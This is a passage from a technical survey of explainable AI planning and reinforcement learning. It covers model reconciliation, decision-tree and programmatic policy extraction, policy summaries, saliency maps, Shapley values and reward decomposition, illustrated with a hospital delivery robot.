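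Suppose instead that the user knows about the badge but wrongly believes that crowds make the hall take 10 minutes. They now expect the robot to fetch a badge and take the corridor, which takes 9 minutes. The robot can do this without saying anything, or it can take the hall in 6 minutes and explain that the hall isn't crowded. Sreedharan and colleagues treat such choices as a single problem, in which the robot picks a plan π and an explanation E that together minimise

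α × (cost of π) + β × (cost of communicating E) + γ × (how odd π still looks after E)

The weights α, β and γ depend on the situation. If the robot must leave no doubt and each minute counts as 1, it should explain whenever the effort of explaining counts for less than the 3 minutes it saves. This effort ideally includes the user's effort to understand as well as the robot's effort to speak.

When there are more differences between the models, the robot can also explain some and adapt to others. In one of the book's examples, the commander of a robot in a damaged building wrongly thinks the robot's best route is blocked, and expects it to take another route that is in fact blocked. The robot can correct both beliefs and take its best route. Or it can tell the commander only about the blocked route and spend time clearing rubble from a third one, which then looks like the best plan to the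 commander. Sreedharan and colleagues call such plans balanced. They treat explaining as another action the planner can include in the plan. According to the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, this makes the problem no harder than ordinary planning.

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) also treats both explanations and expected behaviour as ways to reduce the distance between the robot's model and the user's expectations. It uses this distance to decide what the robot should say about its plan.

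### People as explainers and as judges

A follow-up paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the idea in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside has only the old map. The robot's and commander's models therefore differ only in their maps, such as when rubble now blocks a corridor.

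In Study 1, 22 participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and had to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal by marking changes on the outdated map. The 12 people in the first condition had no other instructions and clearly favoured the model patch, marking every difference between the maps. The 10 people in the second condition also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

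Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people often produce such explanations naturally. The evidence for that is weak, because participants in the second condition were asked for a correct, optimal and minimal explanation, which is close to the definition of a minimally complete one. The study shows that people can produce these explanations on request. Without that request, they preferred to tell their teammate everything, perhaps because the maps differed in only a few places and nobody was short of time. Participants were also more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some of them compared the cost of the plan with that of a specific alternative, much as model restriction does.

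In Study 2, 27 participants played the commander and judged plans on 12 maps. They earned 50 points for correctly saying whether a plan was optimal or merely workable, lost 20 for a wrong answer and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could skip a map without losing points. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible. People who asked for an explanation mostly gave the right answer, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But the published accuracy figures cover only people who asked for an explanation, so we can't tell how many would have been right without one.

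The study also measured how meeting expectations affected plan cost. The robot's own best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed explanations of 2.5 edits. Balanced plans cost 8.5 and needed one edit. Explicable plans needed no edits but cost 16, almost three times as much as the best plans.

Despite that trade-off, explicable plans did not remove the demand for explanations. Participants asked for one about a third of the time, although the plan was already optimal on their own map. They asked considerably more often about the other plans. The exact rates are uncertain, because the paper reports 382 cases that required an explanation, more than the 324 judgements that 27 people could make on 12 maps. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests about explicable plans to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a route, noting that people "are not (cost) optimal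 planners". This matters because, under the whole approach, a plan counts as explained once it is optimal in the user's model, whether or not the user can see that it is.

The number of edits is also only a rough measure of how hard an explanation is to follow. The 2020 survey cites a study in which users valued some edits more than others that were equivalent in theory. Timing also matters. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split explanations into parts and gave each part just before the user would otherwise be surprised. While solving puzzles, participants watched a simulated Mars rover carry out 30 actions, 2 of them random, and marked any actions they found questionable. Those who got a minimally complete explanation all at once marked 7.3 actions on average. Those who got the timed parts marked between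 4.9 and 5.3, depending on the version of the method, and reported a lower mental workload.

Splitting the explanation at random led to worse results, with 8.8 marked actions, so the benefit did not come from smaller portions alone. The analysis excluded 56 of the 150 recruits for invalid responses, mostly or entirely because they missed the random actions. This left only 18 to 20 people in each group, and the groups differed mainly in false alarms.

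### When the robot doesn't know what the user believes

In the search-and-rescue study, the researchers knew the participants' mental models because they had handed out the maps. A robot outside the laboratory rarely knows its user's model. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the robot would have to learn this model, but assumes for simplicity that the robot already has it in the planner's formal language. It also assumes that the user reasons as well as the planner. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that watching people do their own tasks is not enough to learn the user's model, because it shows how people see those tasks and not what they believe about the robot's.

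One reply is to work with a set of possible mental models. The robot marks the facts that the user might or might not believe, and k such facts give up to 2ᵏ models. It then looks for a conformant explanation, which makes the plan optimal in all of them. It only has to check the two extremes. The easiest model has every helpful fact that the user might believe and none of the possible obstacles, while the hardest has every obstacle and none of the help. A plan that works in the hardest model works in all of them. If no other plan is better in the easiest model, none is better in the rest, because a rival plan that works in any of the models also works in the easiest. The same method can explain a plan to several people at once by treating each person's model as one of the possibilities.

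A conformant explanation may tell users things they already know. For example, a robot that isn't sure whether the hospital user knows about the badge would have to mention it. It could instead ask, "Did you know that the corridor needs a badge?" and explain only if the answer is no. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation. They admit that it raises an ethical question, since the robot may stop explaining as soon as the plan looks right to the user, even if the user still has false beliefs that happen to support it.

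The user's question is another source of information about their beliefs. Someone who asks "Why not go straight down the corridor?" must have a model in which that plan works. If the robot assumes this model is a simplified version of its own, it can look for the smallest set of missing details that rules out the foil, which here is the badge. This method also helps users who know all the facts but can't reason through them, because it lets them compare the plan and the foil in a simpler model. The assumption fails when the user has false beliefs, not just missing details. The robot can still refute the foil, but the user may also doubt the robot's own plan and need to ask about its steps separately.

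A third approach uses no explicit mental model. The robot collects people's judgements of plan steps and learns to predict whether a step will make sense to someone given certain information. It then searches for the set of messages that takes the least effort to communicate and after which every step should make sense. This works only if the people who supplied the judgements think like the eventual user.

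Vasileiou and others have developed logic-based versions that represent the two models as sets of logical statements. This extends the method beyond planning models and questions about the best plan, but the robot still needs a way to learn what the user believes. Dung and Son (2022) have the robot question the user in a dialogue with fixed rules. A much simpler mental model may be enough to decide when to explain an action. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the robot keeps a list, for each action, of what a particular user expects it to do next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it.

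These replies deal with the first assumption better than the second. Simplified models and shorter explanations reduce the reasoning that users have to do, but Sreedharan and colleagues say that researchers are still far from an accurate model of people's limited reasoning. Requiring the plan to be optimal also makes things harder for the planner. Sarwar doubts that explanations need an optimal plan, and notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems. Requiring only a plan that is good enough for the user's purpose would be easier, but it would not rule out every alternative.

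### Language models and corrections from the user

Recent work uses language models to find out what the user believes, and also lets the user correct the robot. The original method changes only the user's model, to bring it closer to the robot's. If the hospital had removed the badge lock but the robot's map still showed it, the robot would wrongly correct the user. Chakraborti and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that the user might respond by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but they didn't develop the idea. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), Moorman, Zhao and colleagues don't assume that either side starts with a correct model. The robot has a formal planning model, and a language model processes its dialogue with the user so that the robot and the user can each supply what the other is missing.

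Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. They consider it unrealistic to expect users to spell out their whole mental model. Instead, a language model compares the user's question with the robot's records. If the user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", the system checks four things in order:

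1. whether the robot knows this kind of object at all
2. whether the action is in fact available, in which case there is nothing to explain
3. whether the robot has located such an object in the room
4. whether the action has an unmet precondition; if it has none, the system concludes that nobody trained the robot to do it

The system bases its explanation on the first check that accounts for the problem. The user can then object. For example, if the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's record.

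Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded episodes, each run three times. It was right every time about objects the robot had not located, 79% of the time about unmet preconditions and 78% of the time about how to recover. Many of the errors about preconditions came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet stored under its IKEA product name. A small dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse when it had only the camera image and a general description of the robot, which suggests that the explanations depended on the robot's records and not just on common sense.

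The scores average the judgements of one author and of the language model that produced the answers. The two agreed closely, but neither was independent, and no users have rated the system yet. The system also explains only why the robot can't do something. It could tell the hospital user that the corridor needs a badge, but it couldn't show that taking the hall is faster than fetching a badge, because Besch and colleagues left explanations of why a plan is optimal for future work.

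## Explaining a learned policy as a whole

Model restriction and model reconciliation both start from a planning model. Developers often turn to reinforcement learning because nobody can write such a model, or a good policy, by hand. For example, they may not know the rules for keeping a racing car on the track at speed, but they can reward a program for staying on it and let it learn by trial and error. XRL researchers therefore try to explain the learned policy, because it determines what the agent does and nobody wrote it.

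Someone could write a planning model of the task afterwards, but it would describe the task as its author sees it, and the agent may have learned something else. The planned hospital robot's model counts only minutes, while the learned robot also loses a point for passing patients. Without a badge, the learned robot's expected reward is 20 − 6 − 1 = 13 for taking the hall and 20 − 9 = 11 for fetching a badge and taking the corridor, so both robots take the hall. If the hall took 8.5 minutes, the planned robot would still take it, but the learned one would fetch the badge. An explanation based only on travel times would therefore match the learned robot's choice when the hall takes 6 minutes, but not when it takes 8.5.

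Saulières, who sorts XRL methods by what they explain, counts 176 works on whole policies. Half put the policy into a form people can read. Fewer than 30 summarise it, mostly by showing selected behaviour. The rest redescribe the task's states and actions in terms people understand or provide visual tools for inspecting the policy.

Other surveys divide the field differently. Puiutta and Veith distinguish local from global explanations and built-in from post-hoc ones. Milani and colleagues, according to Saulières, sort methods into those that identify influential features of a state, those that trace behaviour to the training or the task, and those that describe long-term behaviour. Dazeley and colleagues classify methods by whether they deal with the agent's perception or its action. Some methods fit several categories. For example, a decision tree describes a whole policy, and the path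 through the tree explains each single choice.

### Copying a network into a tree

Decision trees are the most common readable form, with 27 of the 88 works. A tree asks a question about the state at each internal node and gives an action at each leaf. Suppose that a nurse sometimes hands the hospital robot a badge before it sets out. Its policy, to take the corridor with a badge and the hall without one, is then a tree with one question and two rules. The action values behind these rules are:

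| State | Value of the hall | Value of the corridor | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 20 − 6 − 1 = 13 | 20 − 9 = 11 (after fetching a badge) | 2 |
| Badge | 20 − 6 − 1 = 13 | 20 − 4 = 16 | 3 |

If a neural network holds the policy, nobody can read these rules off it. VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trains a tree to imitate the network:

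1. Run the network several times and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, choosing a state more often the more a wrong action there could cost.
3. Train a tree on this set with a standard tree-learning algorithm.
4. Let the tree control the agent. Record the states it reaches, label each with the action the network would have chosen, and add them to the records.
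5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the best of the trees.

Step 4 comes from DAGGER, an older imitation algorithm. A small mistake may take the tree to a state that the network never visited, so recordings of the network alone wouldn't include examples of how to recover.

The weighting in step 2 is VIPER's main addition. DAGGER counts every disagreement with the network equally. Bastani and colleagues instead measure how much reward a disagreement gives up. If V and Q are the network's value functions and π is the tree's policy, the loss in state s is

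V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

They prove that this loss, added up over the states the tree can expect to visit, equals the total reward by which the tree falls short of the network. VIPER can't use the loss directly as a weight, because it depends on a tree that doesn't exist yet. It uses the worst case:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

For the hospital robot, the weights are 2 without a badge and 3 with one, as in the last column of the table.

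Bastani and colleagues show why this matters using a row of states with a large prize near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. To win the large prize, the agent must go left almost to the end and then turn down. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy in only one of the states it visits, but it misses the turn and wins nothing. Always going right wins nearly the full amount, despite disagreeing with the best policy almost everywhere. An algorithm that minimizes the number of disagreements would therefore choose the policy that always goes left.

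The trees performed well but varied greatly in size:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

On Atari Pong, DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. However, Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, and they didn't test whether people could understand them. In toy Pong, their verification tool showed that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added a node to correct the tree's action there, then proved that the new tree never loses. They couldn't do the same for Atari Pong because they had no model of how the game works, which such a proof needs even when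 the policy is readable.

The weighting also makes VIPER better at producing controllers than at describing networks. It puts little emphasis on copying the network in states where a wrong action would barely lower the score, so a tree can match the network's score while often choosing different actions. This is harmless if the tree replaces the network, but if the network stays in control and the tree is only a surrogate, the tree may give a wrong account of what the network would do.

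### Policies written as programs

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for a policy among short programs. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program but leaves out its numbers and conditions. For the car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed the program to switch between standard controllers that correct the gap between a sensor reading and a target value. The search looks for a program whose outputs are close to those of a trained neural network. Like VIPER, it keeps collecting situations that the new program gets into and records the network's action in each.

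One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It reads 2 of the car's 29 sensors and in effect aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. On the easier of two tracks, the programs took about 62 seconds a lap and the network took 54. On the harder track, they took 2 minutes 39 seconds and the network took 1 minute 50. But the network crashed on all four tracks it hadn't trained on, while the programs finished every one. No program found without the sketch completed a lap.

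A readable policy explains what the agent does and when more fully than why those actions are good. A reader can predict what the acceleration program will do without learning why 0.44 is a good target. Similarly, the hospital tree shows that the route depends on having a badge, but not that the corridor door requires one.

### Size, performance and newer ways to learn readable policies

Verma's lap times show the usual trade-off between readability and performance, and the 9,757-node tree shows that a policy in a readable form may still grow too large to read. Limiting a tree's size to keep it readable can lower its performance, depending on the task. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), VIPER trees with at most five questions in a row scored 0.46 on one grid-world task, while trees with up to eight, which allow as many as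 256 rules, scored 0.80. On three of the other four grid-world tasks, however, the larger trees did hardly any better.

Imitation is part of the problem, because a small tree may be unable to approximate a network's policy well even when some other small tree would do the task well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this criticism of VIPER and learns a tree policy directly, though it still uses neural networks during training. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

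The 2024 comparison also casts doubt on VIPER's weighting, as it found no advantage over DAGGER for trees small enough to read. On a longer and harder version of cart-pole, the two scored 480 and 476 out of 500. This suggests that the tenfold reduction in size was not typical, but it doesn't contradict the Pong result, since the benefit of weighting should depend on how often a single wrong move is disastrous. Researchers still often build on VIPER and compare new methods with it. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to several agents that act together, and is the only multi-agent work among the 17 tree surrogates in Saulières's survey.

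Research on programmatic policies has followed a similar course. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, argue that special search algorithms like Verma's are unnecessary for some programming languages. They train a ReLU network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and translate it into a program. This works because each unit either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum, like an if-then test. On several control problems, the translated programs were short and did at least as well as those from the specialised algorithms, often much better. However, their tests combine several inputs, so a test such as "0.3 times speed minus 1.2 times angle is above 0" is harder to understand than a question about a badge.

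Even a small tree is readable only if its nodes test things people recognise. A user would learn little from a tree that tests the brightness of single pixels. Saulières describes surrogates that first convert an image into a list of objects and their positions, then learn a tree over that list. The explanation then depends on a second system, which may misidentify the objects.

Researchers rarely test readability on people, and Verma and colleagues say that experiments cannot easily demonstrate it. One exception in Saulières's survey is a user study by Silva and colleagues (2019), which found trees more interpretable than a neural network. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for an agent, had the agent learn a new policy guided by those rules, and repeated the two steps. In three studies, people performed tasks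 significantly better with the learned rules, which is good evidence that the rules are useful. But the method also works when no rule in ordinary language can fully describe the policy, so a person who knows the rules may still not know everything the agent will do.

### Choosing moments to show

Policy summaries avoid the problem of size by leaving the policy as it is and showing people examples of what it does. Watching everything would take too long, and most of it would be dull. A self-driving car might spend an hour stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments in which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as the difference between its best and worst action values:

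I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), with both taken over all actions a

If the agent always picks the action with the highest value, HIGHLIGHTS' importance score for a state equals VIPER's weight for it. VIPER uses this quantity to prioritize states when training a decision tree, while HIGHLIGHTS uses it to choose which states to show a person.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of the most important states. It replaces the least important state in the summary whenever it finds a more important one. It then cuts a short clip around each state, because a single frame would be hard to interpret. In the experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

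For the hospital robot, the start of a trip has importance 3 with a badge and 2 without one. If the robot makes no further choices on the way, a two-moment summary shows it going down the corridor with a badge and through the hall without one. A one-moment summary would leave out the hall, the route the user asked about. Even with both clips, viewers have to notice the badge and guess that it determined the route.

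Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a small bonus for picking the better agent. In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, from random clips, and from the first clips of a game. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

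Random clips are a more informative comparison than the opening of a game, which was misleading because the best agent seems to have looked reckless at the start. HIGHLIGHTS did significantly better than random clips for only one of the three pairs of agents, but in a second experiment with 48 people it did so for all three.

The second experiment also tested a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which avoids filling the summary with similar moments. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. For the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. Many participants explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which the weakest agent got caught by a ghost. For the other two pairs, the two versions did not differ significantly.

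People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In both experiments, people sometimes made better choices after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips, without being more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

### Failures that a summary misses

A summary can leave out failures that a user needs to know about. HIGHLIGHTS calculates importance from the agent's own action values, so it is least reliable where those values are wrong. If the hospital robot had never learned that a wet floor is dangerous, it would assign similar values to the wet and dry routes, and the algorithm would score the choice between them as unimportant. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states people care about. A summary also can't show situations that never came up in the simulations.

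The formula has another weakness, which VIPER's weighting shares. Suppose the robot could also throw the parcel down a stairwell, with a value of −30 whether or not it has a badge. The importance of the two starting states would rise from 2 and 3 to 43 and 46. Both would look highly important because of an action the robot would never take, and the difference between the routes would hardly affect the scores.

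*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes another way to choose the moments, based on machine teaching, which selects examples from which a simulated learner could work out the agent's reward function. For the hospital robot, a good example would be a trip on which it took a route without patients even though the hall was half a minute faster. That would show that passing patients counts against a route, which importance scores are not designed to show. The method depends on people drawing the same conclusions from the examples as the simulated learner does.

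*I Don't Think So* (2021) presents a method for comparing agents that shows users the moments in which the agents disagree. Separate summaries can make two agents look equally good, because the agents may act alike in their most important states and still differ greatly in overall ability. Amir and Amir had themselves suggested showing disagreements. The method is a convincing answer for anyone choosing between two agents, but it doesn't help with a failure that both share.

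### Asking when the agent does something

Users can also look for failures by asking about situations that worry them. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's policy and answers questions such as "When do you do X?" It works with hand-written controllers as well as learned ones. The system starts with a list of yes-or-no facts that people have names for, such as "the robot holds a badge". It then finds the states in which the robot does X and looks for a short combination of these facts that is true in those states and false in the others. If the hospital user asks "When do you take the corridor?", the system answers "When I hold a badge."

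This is one branch of the hospital tree, produced on request, so the user never has to read the whole policy. But the answer can only use facts on the list. If the list didn't include the badge, the system would have to describe the corridor trips by another fact that happened to coincide with them, such as the time of day.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extends such answers to groups of agents that each decide for themselves, where the order of events can vary from run to run. Its methods answer "When", "Why not" and "What" questions, and also summarise the order of tasks and which agents cooperate. The paper reports that both the answers and the summaries helped people answer questions about the agents significantly better, though the studies were small (21 people for the answers and 20 for the summaries). The paper's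 2025 version reports that people rated the new summaries as slightly more complete than the older kind, with no significant difference on the other measures of quality. As with HIGHLIGHTS, people's impressions of an explanation did not closely match their performance with it.

### Summaries written by language models

Viewers of clips have to find the pattern themselves, but language models can now propose one in words. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which first turns an agent's runs into text, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", followed by the action. It then gives a language model these records and a description of the task, and asks it to summarise the agent's strategy. If the records are too long, the model summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries. The system generates several candidate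 summaries, measures how far each is from their average meaning, and picks one at a moderate distance to avoid both generalities and odd details.

An earlier paper on the system, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), gives detailed results for small grid worlds. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with half credit for partial matches. The students agreed with 82% of SySLLM's points on the same scale. Every student rejected SySLLM's point that an agent frequently checked for walls. The students watched only two minutes of video for each agent, so their agreement shows that a summary fits the behaviour in the videos but doesn't establish that it fits the policy.

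In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's text to clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. But when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips on any of the three questions. On one question, participants with the text were significantly more confident.

The participants' comments suggest that readers can mistake a description of an agent's behaviour for the mechanism behind it. Several liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, and one believed it had revealed "code that the agent is using", such as a rule to turn right at walls. That rule may describe the behaviour well, but the language model had seen only observations, actions and rewards, and nobody had found such a rule in the agent's neural network. People watching clips can make the same mistake, but they know that the interpretation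 is their own. SySLLM used GPT-4-turbo, and a newer model would probably write more accurate summaries, but it would still have to infer the reasons from the agent's behaviour and rewards.

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain an agent's decisions, using rewards that reflect the variety of human judgements about explanations. Human and AI evaluators predicted the agent's real decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of models trained with standard feedback methods. Testing whether evaluators can predict decisions is stricter than asking which explanation they prefer, because a pleasant but wrong description should fail. It still can't show whether the stated reasons are the real ones, since someone who believed in the right-turn rule could predict most of the agent's turns.

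## Explaining a single choice made by a learned policy

Someone who can predict the learned hospital robot's routes may still ask why it took the hall this morning. Of the works on single actions that Saulières reviewed, 54 identify the state features that influenced the choice, and 31 describe the consequences the agent could expect. An explainer could therefore tell the user which part of the camera image influenced the robot, what reward it gained by taking the hall, or what taking the hall brings about. The first answer explains the choice by the input, the second by the rewards, and the third by how the world works.

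### Blurring part of the picture

Saliency maps are the most common method, with 32 works. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make them for agents that play Atari video games. The agent's neural network gives each action a score, which determines the action's probability, and also estimates the state value V. To make a map, the method does the following:

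1. It blurs a small patch of the current frame around a point (i, j).
2. It runs the network on the original frame and on the altered one.
3. It measures how much the action scores differ.
4. It repeats this for points across the whole frame and colours each point according to the difference.

Let I be the frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M(i, j) a mask that is strongest at the point and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame I′ mixes the two pictures pixel by pixel, and the saliency S of the point is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores u:

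I′ = I × (1 − M(i, j)) + A × M(i, j)

S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Replacing u with V gives a second map, which shows what affects the agent's estimate of its future reward. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because it removes information without adding much, whereas a grey square would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

Suppose the hospital robot chooses its route from a camera image that includes its own gripper, and scores the hall 2.0 and the corridor 1.0. If blurring the gripper changes the scores to 1.6 and 1.4, the gripper's saliency is ½(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.16. If blurring a poster changes neither score, its saliency is 0. The map marks the gripper, but the user has to guess that the badge missing from it is what mattered. Squaring also removes the direction of the change, so the map doesn't show whether the gripper counted for or against the hall. The measure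 can also mark things that make no difference to the choice. A blur that raised both scores by 1 would get a saliency of 1 without changing the probability of choosing either route, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores.

### What the maps revealed about Atari agents

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose reasons they already knew. At the top of each frame, they added pixels that encoded an expert agent's most likely move, then trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints.

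They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent's strategy as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the gain may come from watching the agents twice.

The maps also helped with debugging. Agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly showed little response to the ghosts, which led the researchers to discover that being caught by a ghost did not reduce their reward.

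Conclusions are less secure when nobody knows the answer beforehand. In Pong, a saliency map of a strong agent showed that, as the ball approached, the agent responded to little except its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting an opponent whose movements it could predict exactly. But they blurred only the newest frame, and the agent's memory may have held the ball's path from earlier frames. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which attempts to test such claims by experiment, lists this conclusion among 46 claims that researchers drew from saliency maps.

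Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add tests of this kind in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They sum the saliency over each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and track the totals through training. In Breakout, agents trained with two algorithms that learn action values ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with two other algorithms, which learn a policy alongside a state value. Changing the colour of the bricks made the first group's scores collapse but hardly affected the second group's. Changing the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group.

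This is much better evidence than a map alone, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. The totals also showed that agents trained in a version of Pong with a second, worthless ball continued to respond to that ball and sometimes played it. However, the method describes an agent's habits over many frames, and someone has to label the objects first. It could establish that the hospital robot generally relies on its gripper, but not what the gripper contributed to its choice this morning.

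### Dividing the credit among features

Shapley values put a number on each feature's contribution to a particular choice. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, treat the features of a state as the members. Let v(C) be the probability of the chosen action when the explainer knows only the features in the set C. The features then become known one at a time, and the Shapley value of feature i is the average change it makes over all possible orders:

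φᵢ = average of [v(C with i) − v(C)], where C holds the features that came before i

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the contributions must add up to the whole change, and a feature that never changes v must have a contribution of zero. Beechey and colleagues apply the same calculation to the reward the agent can expect and to the agent's prediction of that reward. They argue that earlier work often confused these three targets, so it was unclear what the contributions explained.

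The fairness conditions don't specify how to treat a feature whose value is unknown. Suppose the hospital robot has a badge on half its trips, always in the morning, and takes the hall on an afternoon trip without one. With no features known, the probability of the hall is 0.5. One common approach fills in the missing features with the values that usually accompany the known ones. Knowing that it is afternoon then implies that there is no badge, so either feature alone raises the probability to 1. Each feature gets a credit of 0.25, even though the policy uses only the badge and not the time of day.

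Another approach fills in the missing feature from all trips, whatever the time of day. This gives the badge the full 0.5, but it requires evaluating the policy on a badge in the afternoon, which never happens. The right approach depends on whether the user wants to know what the policy computes or what would help an observer predict what it will do.

Exact Shapley values also require a calculation for every subset of features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same framework and aims to estimate these values with less computation.

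### Comparing actions reward by reward

Reward decomposition keeps different kinds of reward separate, so it can show the hospital user what the robot gained by taking the hall. Even a perfect list of influential features wouldn't show this. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) had programmers label the kinds of reward in their code. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) developed the idea into a way to compare any two actions.

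An ordinary agent learns a single value for each action, such as 13 for the hall. With decomposition, it learns a value Q_c for each type of reward c, and these add up to the usual action value:

Q(s, a) = sum of Q_c(s, a) over all types c

For the hospital robot without a badge, the values are:

| Type of reward | Take the hall | Fetch a badge, take the corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 20 | 0 |
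| Time | −6 | −9 | +3 |
| Disturbance | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | +2 |

The last column is the reward difference explanation. In general, it is the vector

Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = **Q**(s, a₁) − **Q**(s, a₂)

where **Q** lists the values for all the types. Positive entries are reasons for a₁ and negative entries are reasons against it. Here, the hall is 3 points better on time and 1 point worse on disturbance.

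Some tasks have more than ten types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. To find them:

1. Add up the sizes of the negative entries to get the total disadvantage d. For the hall, d = 1.
2. Find the smallest set of positive entries whose sum is greater than d. This set is MSX⁺. Time alone is enough, because 3 > 1.
3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest entry to get v. Time is the only entry, so v = 0.
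4. Find the smallest set of negative entries whose sizes add up to more than v. This set is MSX⁻, and it shows why MSX⁺ needs all its entries. Here it contains disturbance.

The resulting explanation is "The hall saves enough time to outweigh disturbing the patients." If the hall also saved half a point of battery power, the explanation would leave out the battery saving, because the time saved would still outweigh the disturbance on its own.

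The method also explains why the learned robot fetches a badge when the hall takes 8.5 minutes. The comparison shows −0.5 for time and +1 for disturbance, so the choice was decided by disturbance to patients.

### When the parts don't fit the policy

The separate values are useful only if they all describe the same behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensure this by choosing the next action a⁺ with the highest total and updating every part as if the agent will take that action:

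Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in a small grid world their networks came very close to the correct values.

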